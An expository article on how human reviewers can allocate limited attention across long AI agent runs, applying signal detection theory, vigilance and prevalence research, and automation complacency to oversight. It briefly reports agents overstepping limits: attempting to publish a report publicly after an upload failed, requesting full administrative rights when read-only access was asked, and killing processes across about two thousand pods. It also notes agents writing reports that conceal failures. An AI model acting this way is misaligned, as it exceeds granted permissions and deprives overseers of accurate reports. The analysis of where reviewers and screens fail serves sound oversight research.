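# Rationing a human reviewer's attention across long AI agent runs

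## What a reviewer of long agent runs is asked to do

In human review of AI agents, a person called the reviewer checks the work that an AI system does on its own, and can stop, correct or reject it. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. Besides producing text, it can read and change files, run commands, query databases or send messages. Companies use agents mostly for programming, and increasingly for research, data analysis, customer service and office work. Agents now act so fast, and in such numbers, that no reviewer can look at everything they do. Reviewers must therefore ration a few hours of attention across a very large amount of work.

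In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They say that to intervene, people must both understand that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. A reviewer who reads about a deletion an hour later may understand it fully but have no control over it. A reviewer with an "approve" button for a command they cannot read has control but lacks understanding.

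### Runs and actions

The computer scientist Ian Foster distinguishes agents from ordinary software by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A programmer writes the steps of an ordinary program in advance, so an inspector can read them before it runs. An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a step based on the goal and what it has observed so far, a tool carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next one. An inspector can examine the goal, the tools and the permissions beforehand, but not the steps, because they are only produced during the run. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that this makes overseeing such systems less a matter of giving commands than of allocating attention.

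An agent run is one continuous piece of work by an AI agent, made up of many actions. An action is a single step with an effect, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Most actions are routine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on its Claude models. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A typical irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. These figures are estimates because Claude classified the actions.

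Single actions are convenient to count, but judging harm one action at a time is slightly misleading. Reading a customer file may be routine, and so may posting text to a public page, but reading the file and then posting its contents is a data leak. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own sample, which shows each action in isolation and not how actions combine over a run.

### How long and how numerous runs have become

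The length of an agent run can mean two things. The first is the difficulty of the task, which researchers express as the time a skilled person would need for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements of this in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The second meaning is how long the agent itself works before it stops, which is usually far shorter because agents work faster than people and most requests are small.

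In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop lasted around 45 seconds in the months before February 2026. But the longest 0.1% of stretches ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. These figures are almost a year old and probably understate how long agents run now, since Anthropic promotes its newer models as practical to leave running for hours.

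Counting actions gives a better idea of a reviewer's load than counting minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly 40 actions in total. The agent took about five actions per instruction for novices in the subject and twelve for experts, so the people best able to judge its work also have the most to review.

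People also run many agents in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with agents running simultaneously. Outside the company, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had made at least one request by May that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's whole research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of agent work, assuming an eight-hour workday.

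Agents still need people on longer runs. In the six months before that publication, over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures from the company, which showed agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A reviewer therefore receives much sound work mixed with a good deal that still needs correction, and the two look the same on the surface.

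### Four places to look

A person can review an agent's work at four points: when the agent proposes a plan, when it is about to take an action, while it runs, and after it finishes. Review at each point protects against different failures.

**Approving a plan.** Many agents can set out what they intend to do and wait for consent. A reviewer who reads the plan can catch a misunderstood goal, a bad approach or a missing requirement before the agent starts work. This takes little time, since one page may cover hundreds of actions. It also matches how people and agents already divide the work. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions.

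An agent's plan leaves out everything the agent will decide later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent had to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. A reviewer of the original plan would have had nothing to object to, because the agent improvised the dangerous step after the upload failed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of this gap, describing experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

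**Approving each action.** An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally showed one by default before running a command or modifying a file. Of the four places, only this one lets a person stop a particular harmful action before it has any effect. It works if the reviewer recognises the harm from what is on the screen, which can take some thought. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The command would have looked ordinary to anyone who did not compare the role with the request.

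When a person must approve every step, the agent sits idle until they answer. Anthropic says that person faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Users approve 97% of them. Approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In the sample of customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most approval prompts in new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers. Such a check is a screen, which uses fixed rules or a model to decide which actions to allow, which to block, and which to escalate, meaning send to a person.

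**Watching a run and interrupting it.** A reviewer can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to do this. They let more actions through without approval than new users do, and they interrupt more often, in around 9% of stretches of work compared with 5%. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

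Interrupting an agent works for errors that build up gradually, such as when it has misread a requirement and is writing file after file on the wrong assumption, but is of little use against harm that happens in a single step. In Anthropic's third internal case, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs), with deletions queued next that would have destroyed running training jobs. Someone watching the log would have seen the command at about the moment it took effect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents also produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and the material is dense and scattered. A reviewer with several agents running can watch at most one at a time, and there may be nobody watching agents left on overnight.

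**Checking the result.** Finally, a reviewer can check the finished work. At Nuro, one of the companies that Anthropic cites, research agents work overnight and submit proposed code changes for review by morning. The reviewer has time to run tests and judge the work as a whole, including combinations of steps that looked harmless individually. If the result has not gone into use, rejecting it wastes only the effort spent on it. This applies to much of programming, because a proposed change doesn't affect the product until someone merges it.

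This kind of review cannot undo side effects. Even if the finished code is flawless, the agent may already have sent an email, posted a secret on a public page or deleted rows from a database. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI systems make errors in patterns that a review of outputs does not detect, and that agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures. A late check can still help with future runs, because the organisation can change the agent's permissions or instructions. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, which aims to stop a single output before it does harm.

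### A running case

Suppose that the agents in one organisation take 10,000 actions a day, and that 40 of these are harmful. One reviewer has 390 minutes a day for checking, and a careful review takes three minutes, so the review capacity, the number of cases the reviewer can examine with care, is 130 a day. All of these figures are fictional, but the volume is realistic enough, since 10,000 actions spread over the 60 agent-hours of a very heavy user would be about one every 22 seconds. Nobody knows with much confidence how often real agents do harm, and the rate varies with the agent and the task, so the figure of 40 is not an estimate of it. The example also treats all 40 harmful actions as equally bad, though in reality one leaked password may matter more than a dozen broken files.

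Reviewing every action carefully would take 30,000 minutes, or 77 of the reviewer's working days, for each day of agent work. Dividing the reviewer's time equally would allow 2.3 seconds per action. A reviewer who picked 130 actions at random each day and judged them all correctly would catch an average of about one harmful action every two days, out of 40 per day.

The base rate is the share of actions that are harmful or wrong. Here it is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. A base rate this low makes some familiar measures of success worthless. For example, a reviewer who approved every action without reading it would be 99.6% accurate.

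A more useful description sorts each decision by a reviewer or screen into one of four outcomes. Objecting to a harmful action is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Objecting to a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct pass. The table shows these outcomes for an imaginary screen that flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through |
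|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful actions | 36 hits | 4 misses |
| 9,960 harmless actions | 498 false alarms | 9,462 correct passes |

This screen has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 534 actions, of which only 36 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is therefore 6.7%, or about one in fifteen. Precision is low because there are 249 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than hits. At a base rate of 10%, the same screen would have a precision of 67%.

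The reviewer also cannot get through 534 flagged actions, which would take almost 27 hours. By reviewing 130 of them in no particular order, the reviewer would see about nine of the 40 harmful actions. A perfect ordering would put all 40 first, and the reviewer would finish them in two hours.

Anyone who sets up such a system has to decide how many cases to escalate. The escalation rate, the share of all actions that go to a reviewer, can be at most 1.3% here if each case is to get three minutes. Escalating more cases catches more harmful actions only if the reviewer can still judge them well in less time. They also have to decide which cases to escalate, and that choice makes the difference between catching nine harmful actions and catching 40. Finally, they need a way to tell whether the review works. A false alarm usually comes to light because somebody wanted the action and complains.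 A miss looks like a correct pass until the damage appears. If the reviewer objects to nothing all day, the agents may have done nothing wrong, or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

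## Describing a reviewer by hits and false alarms

A reviewer who lets a harmful action through may have seen nothing wrong with it, or may have had a suspicion but thought it too weak to justify stopping the agent. Signal detection theory separates these two failures by comparing a person's hits with their false alarms. According to Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), statisticians and psychologists gave the theory its modern form in the early 1950s. Doctors later adopted it to evaluate diagnostic tests, and engineers use it to evaluate machine learning systems.

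### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory starts from an observation by the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. When someone lifts the same weight many times, it feels slightly heavier on some lifts than on others because of random variation in the nervous system. A person comparing two similar weights will therefore sometimes pick the wrong one as heavier because it did feel heavier, not because they were guessing.

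A reviewer's impressions of an agent's actions vary in a similar way and can be placed on a scale from "looks fine" to "looks alarming". Harmless actions mostly fall near the low end, but some look bad, such as a command that deletes a folder of temporary files. Harmful actions mostly fall higher up, but some look ordinary, such as the request for an administrator role in the billing case at Anthropic. On a graph, the two groups form bell-shaped curves that overlap in the middle.

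The reviewer picks a cut-off on this scale and objects to every action above it. The hit rate is the share of the harmful curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off catches every harmful action without stopping some harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the reviewer objects to nothing to the point where they object to everything. If the reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, the curve is a straight diagonal line, because any increase in the hit rate brings an equal increase in the false-alarm rate. The better the reviewer can tell them apart, the more the curve bends towards the corner with 100% hits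 and no false alarms. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the reviewer's ability, and their position along it depends on how ready they are to object.

### Calculating d′ and the criterion

Discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a positive c needs relatively strong evidence before objecting, and one with a negative c objects readily.

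Nobody can observe the curves directly, but anyone who knows the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can work out both numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a normal distribution below which that proportion lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the distribution lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have the function built in, and in Excel it is NORM.S.INV.

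The formulas follow from the picture. If the harmless curve is centred at 0 and 10% of harmless actions lie above the cut-off, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above 0, which is −z(10%). If 80% of harmful actions lie above the same cut-off, the centre of the harmful curve is 0.84 standard deviations above the cut-off, which is z(80%). The distance between the centres is the sum, about 2.12. The midpoint is at 1.06, and the cut-off lies 0.22 above it, so c is 0.22.

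Suppose this reviewer's hit rate falls from 80% to 50%. The table shows two ways this could happen. The last column gives the accuracy the reviewer would have if they could judge all 10,000 actions in the running case.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original performance | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 90.0% |
| More reluctant to object | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 1.06 | 98.1% |
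| Less able to see the difference | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 89.8% |

If false alarms fall to 1.7% along with the hits, d′ hasn't changed. The reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence before flagging an action. If false alarms stay at 10%, the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. Accuracy is a poor guide to either change. It rises by eight percentage points in the first case, even though the reviewer misses 12 more harmful actions a day, and it barely changes in the second, even though d′ falls by 40%.

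The value of c rises in the last row even though the reviewer objects to harmless actions exactly as often as before, because c measures distance from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint moves when the curves come closer together.

### Why the remedies differ

If only the criterion has moved, the organisation should find out why the reviewer has become reluctant to object, rather than provide more training in recognising harm. Colleagues may complain whenever an agent stops, or, as Gaube and colleagues warn, productivity targets may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Changing the targets, or telling the reviewer which mistakes matter most, could restore the old hit rate.

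Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious works badly if d′ has fallen. With a d′ of 1.28, the reviewer could get back to 80% hits only by objecting to 33% of harmless actions, which in the running case would mean about 3,300 false alarms instead of 996. They need more time per case, better information, or help from someone who knows the subject. When a reviewer's detection falls over a long watch, it also matters whether d′ has fallen or the reviewer has become less willing to object.

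Changes to a system's design can also move the criterion without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI support that recommends an answer with support that helps people weigh hypotheses. With the hypothesis-based design, people kept roughly the same evidence threshold as they had without AI help. The paper argues that evaluations based on accuracy, or on how often people agree with the AI, do not reveal such shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that check recommendations. It considers whether a long record of the steps behind a recommendation makes errors harder to recognise, which would lower d′, or makes the checker more doubtful, which would move the criterion. The study found a shift in the criterion.

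Neither quantity can be worked out from an approval rate alone. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Users who rejected a random 3% without reading them would have the same approval rate and a d′ of zero. But in the running case, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 could also approve 97% of actions while catching nearly 60% of the harmful ones. Telling these two kinds of reviewer apart requires a set of actions known to be harmful and a set known to be harmless.

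The set of harmful actions also has to be large enough. If a reviewer catches all nine of nine harmful actions, their hit rate is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction that subtracts half a case, giving 8.5 out of 9, or 94%. This makes the formula usable, but nine cases are still very few. When many people score 0% or 100%, Wixted recommends changing the test instead.

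### Where the cut-off should be

A reviewer's best cut-off depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The likelihood ratio of a reviewer's impression of an action is how many times more probable that impression would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. A ratio of 5 means that harmful actions give this impression five times as often as harmless ones do.

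Let p be the base rate. Before looking, the odds that an action is harmful are p to (1 − p). After looking, they are those odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Letting the action through risks the cost of a miss, and objecting risks the cost of a false alarm. Objecting is the cheaper choice on average when the odds of harm, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives the rule:

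object when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This version assigns zero cost to correct decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also calculates the best criterion from the probability of a signal, the ratio of costs and benefits, and d′.

With a base rate of 0.4%, the first part of the formula is 0.996 / 0.004, or 249. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the reviewer should object when the likelihood ratio exceeds 249 / 50, or about 5. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold falls to about 0.25.

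| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 5.0 | 62% | 3.5% | 25 of 40 | 344 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.25 | 96% | 34% | 38 of 40 | about 3,400 |

Both rows assume a d′ of 2.12 and a reviewer who judges all 10,000 actions. The same reviewer should behave very differently depending on what is at stake. A threshold of 0.25 means objecting even when the evidence points mildly towards harmlessness. If a miss is more than 249 times as bad as a false alarm, unexamined actions should be stopped, because the average loss from letting one through is greater than the loss from stopping it. Below that ratio, they should be let through.

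The cut-off should therefore vary with what the agent is doing. An edit to a draft that someone can reverse in seconds should have a high cut-off, and an email to thousands of customers should have a low one. People will usually have to guess how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but even a rough guess at whether it is 50 or 1,000 times as bad changes the right cut-off a great deal.

The base rate in the formula should be the rate among the cases the reviewer sees. The imaginary screen in the running case flags 36 harmful actions and 498 harmless ones, so the odds against harm are about 14 to 1 among flagged actions, compared with 249 to 1 among all actions. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the reviewer should object to a flagged action when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.28. Among the actions the screen lets through, only four in 9,466 are harmful, so the threshold is 47. *Quantifying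 Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the general point that a person working behind an automated classifier should use one criterion for cases it flags and another for the rest. The calculation here assumes that the reviewer has evidence of their own. If they only notice the same suspicious word that set off the screen, they are counting one piece of evidence twice.

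The best criterion also changes as agents improve. If the base rate halved to 0.2%, the threshold for a miss as bad as 50 false alarms would double to about 10. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a compatible result from a model of people who accept or reject an AI system's advice. A neutral attitude is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can make them worse when the person is. A rising approval rate may therefore be a sensible response to a better agent, although it could equally be a sign of inattention.

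The formula leaves out the time it takes to form an impression, about three minutes in the running case. A reviewer can use the formula to decide what to do with an impression they already have, but not to decide how many actions to examine.

### Applying the theory to human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for studying people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, by which they mean inaccurate or unfair outputs. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The paper is a theoretical argument with examples, and most of it concerns unfairness, which is harder to fit into the theory than inaccuracy.

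Langer and colleagues divide the influences on an overseer into task, system and personal factors, and argue that these may affect both sensitivity and response bias. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes Langer and Baum, also treat monitoring as signal detection. They describe overseers as searching for cues and gathering evidence until it warrants stepping in, and list many things that help or hinder this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division into technical design, individual factors and the working environment. The table sorts some of the influences that these two groups name, based on the definitions of d′ and the criterion rather than on experimental results.

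| | Mainly affects d′ | Mainly affects the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Task and workplace | Time to examine each case | Perceived cost of errors and of stepping in; targets that reward fast acceptance |
| System | Valid confidence estimates; evidence in one place instead of scattered across several tools | Alerts that change how likely a problem seems |
| Person | Training and knowledge of the subject | Prior beliefs about how reliable the system is |

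Some influences affect both the criterion and d′. Trust in an agent makes a reviewer want stronger evidence before objecting, which raises the criterion. It may also lead them to stop looking for evidence, in which case they become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and d′ falls too. Sterz and colleagues discuss this second effect as automation bias, in which people use a system's output as a substitute for seeking information themselves.

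*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested "cognitive forcing", a way to counter automation bias, by requiring physicians to make an independent assessment first. This did not make their oversight more effective. The paper concludes that malfunctions may be difficult for physicians to detect, and recommends that AI systems provide better cues, such as indicators of uncertainty. Such cues would address low d′. The experiment concerned diagnosis, so its result may not carry over to people checking an agent's commands.

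A reviewer with a high d′ and a sensible criterion may still fail to prevent harm if they lack the control to act. Besides understanding and control, Sterz and colleagues require a reviewer to have self-control and fitting intentions, which neither d′ nor the criterion measures.

The two numbers can also describe a machine. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models that decide when to act, counting a hit each time a model acts when it should. A screen's d′ can therefore be compared with that of the reviewer behind it if both are tested on the same actions.

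### How well the theory fits agent runs

In a typical laboratory test of detection, people judge separate items, and the experimenter knows the right answer to each. Wixted's main example is a memory test in which participants see 50 faces and say which were on an earlier list. An agent run differs in several ways.

**Harmful actions vary in kind.** The simple formulas assume that the bell curves for harmful and harmless actions have the same spread. Harmful actions probably vary much more, since a mass deletion is obvious and an overly broad permission can be almost invisible. A reviewer with a 50% hit rate could be catching every crude error and no subtle ones, in which case lowering their cut-off would add mostly false alarms. Wixted notes that real data often depart from the equal-spread assumption, and that the area under the ROC curve is a more robust measure in practice. A reviewer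 who rates how suspicious each action is, instead of only allowing or refusing it, provides several points on that curve at once.

**People disagree about what is harmful.** Without agreement, nobody can say whether an objection was a hit or a false alarm. Langer and colleagues say that anyone applying the theory to judgements of unfairness must first choose a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. It is unclear whether an overseer at the firm using the software has to accept that definition. Agents raise similar questions, such as whether posting an internal document on a shared drive is a leak or ordinary teamwork.

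When harmful actions are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort a reviewer's measured performance. Suppose that the people who label the 10,000 actions in the running case correctly mark all 40 harmful ones, but also mark 40 harmless ones as harmful, an error rate of one in 250. A reviewer who truly has 80% hits and 10% false alarms would object to 32 of the harmful actions and about four of the mislabelled ones. Their measured hit rate would be 36 out of 80, or 45%, and their measured d′ would be about 1.2 instead of 2.1. An organisation could then retrain the reviewer for months when the errors were in the labels.

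**Actions in a run depend on one another.** An agent that misreads a requirement may make ten bad edits in a row. If the 40 harmful actions in the running case came from four such runs, a hit rate of 50% might mean only that the reviewer understood two runs and misunderstood the other two. That is much weaker evidence of the reviewer's ability than 40 separate judgements.

Dependence can also help a reviewer, because one bad action is a reason to suspect the next. For example, a confirmed error might raise the chance of harm in each remaining action of that run from 0.4% to 10%. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the best threshold then drops from 5 to 0.18, so the reviewer should not keep a constant criterion but object to any remaining action that does not look clearly safe.

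**Harm may lie in a sequence of actions.** An agent might read a customer file and later post its contents on a public page, and each step may look routine. A reviewer who judges such steps one at a time can barely distinguish them from harmless ones, so d′ is close to zero and changing the criterion won't help. According to Gaube and colleagues, the main difficulties of monitoring AI include signals that appear only in aggregate or are spread across parts of a system.

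The natural response is to have the reviewer judge whole runs, so that both steps are seen together. This also changes the proportion of cases that are harmful, and therefore the best threshold. At 40 actions per run, the example's 10,000 actions would form 250 runs. If each harmful action were in a different run, 16% of runs would contain harm. If the harmful actions were concentrated in four runs, 1.6% would. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the corresponding thresholds are about 0.1 and 1.2, compared with 5 for single actions. A reviewer's d′ and best criterion therefore mean little unless we know whether the reviewer is judging actions or runs.

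## How detection falls with time, rarity and trust

A reviewer's d′ and criterion can change within an hour. People miss more targets after a long watch, when targets are rare, and when they trust a machine to handle the problem. Someone checking AI agents may face all three conditions at once. But the classic experiments used clock hands, X-ray images and flight simulators, and reading an agent's commands differs from those tasks in ways that could weaken the effects.

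### Time on watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could work before they began to miss signals. Shalev describes his test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. The pointer took a double step 12 times in 20 minutes, or 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each one. They missed far more double steps after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully.

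Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. In the curves they reproduce from three laboratories, people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start and 50% to 75% at the end. They report that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decrement by interrupting people or telling them how well they were doing, but not by urging them to pay attention.

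Researchers still dispute why detection falls. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe two theories in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* in which people give the task less and less attention. Resource depletion theory holds that watching uses up a limited mental capacity. Resource control theory holds that the capacity stays the same, but people let it drift to other thoughts. Either process would lower d′. Another explanation is that people at first overestimate how often signals will come. As they learn how rare signals are, they want more evidence before reporting one, which raises the criterion. People may also have lapses, when they stop attending altogether and respond regardless of what is in front of them.

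Early experiments gave different results. Klein and Feltmate recount that in 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that only the criterion changed, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that d′ fell in a faster task. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to favour a fall in d′. It covered 138 experimental conditions, and in most of them people became less able to distinguish signals from other events. The average effect size was 0.71, fairly large by the usual conventions.

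Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this kind of evidence for a fall in d′ in 2016. Hits fall both when d′ falls and when the criterion rises, but false alarms tend to rise in the first case and fall in the second. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall when the criterion rises, and the drop in hits looks like a fall in d′.

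For example, suppose a watcher has 90% hits and 0.1% false alarms in the first half of a session, and a stricter criterion lowers these to 80% and 0.02% in the second. The true d′ is about 4.4 in both halves. But if each half contains only 200 harmless items, the experimenter will probably record no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces each zero with half a false alarm, which gives a d′ of 4.1 for the first half and 3.6 for the second. The watcher has only become more reluctant to object, but appears to have lost ability. An organisation that tests its own reviewers on a few hundred harmless actions could easily make the same mistake. For this reason, *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) recommends tasks that produce more false alarms.

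Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For another, some were animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers counted all the words, d′ appeared to fall over time. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, d′ held steady and only the criterion shifted. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018) ran the task in a laboratory with 130 people and replicated the results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures.

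Fraulini and colleagues replied in *A Critical Examination Of The Research And Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that Thomson's group had misinterpreted earlier research and neglected important parts of it. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they think this doesn't justify dismissing every reported loss.

McCarley and Yamani took a different approach in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it at each strength. The S-shaped curve moves sideways if the criterion changes and becomes flatter if d′ falls. If people lapse more often, the top of the curve drops, because they sometimes miss even the strongest signals. Among 99 young adults, all three changes occurred between the start and end of the task.

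A later study with 356 participants, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found that people adopted a stricter criterion and lapsed more often as time passed, but it found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even at a forced pace of 40 judgements a minute, chosen to encourage such a loss. The best current evidence therefore suggests that most of the decrement comes from the stricter criterion and lapses. In agent review, the kind of error a person misses may help distinguish the two. A reviewer who approves a command to delete the production database late in the day has probably lapsed, whereas one who misses only borderline cases may have become stricter about what counts as evidence.

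### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose four-fold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This is known as the prevalence effect.

The prevalence effect depends on how common targets are, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long someone has been looking. People miss rare targets even when they have time to look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, while screening images stay in view until the person moves on. Training doesn't remove the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security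 officers, as well as in drivers looking out for hazards.

Much of the effect looks like a criterion shift. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. This shift would make sense if they only wanted to minimise errors. With a d′ of 2.12, the criterion that minimises errors misses 14% of targets when half of the cases contain one, and 87% when 1% do. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, however, the best criterion at 1% is the same as the error-minimising one at 50%. An organisation that judges reviewers on accuracy alone therefore encourages them to use a criterion that misses most rare harm.

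The criterion may not be the whole explanation, because eye-tracking studies show that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Someone reviewing an agent run who did the same would leave part of the evidence unread. For moving displays, however, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the misses to how strongly an item must stand out before it draws attention, rather than to people ending their search early.

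The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. This improved detection of rare targets but also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence still had more influence than reward. Planting fake threats among real bags is another possible remedy, but in agent review it may be most useful for testing the reviewer.

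A screen reduces the number of cases the reviewer sees and makes harmful actions more common among them. In the running case, the imaginary screen raises the share of harmful actions from 0.4% to 6.7%. That should help, but 6.7% still counts as low prevalence in this research. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. If the reviewer also missed 40%, they would catch about five of the nine harmful actions among the 130 cases they examine.

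### Trust in automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people supervise a machine that does part of their job. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

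After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. The researchers called this complacency, meaning that people check automation too little because they have come to rely on it. When watching the system was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

This last result matters for how organisations assign reviewers. A programmer who answers approval prompts during other work is much like a participant who also had to fly the aircraft. A person whose only job is to review agents may be less prone to complacency, but a half-hour simulator session cannot show whether that would last for months.

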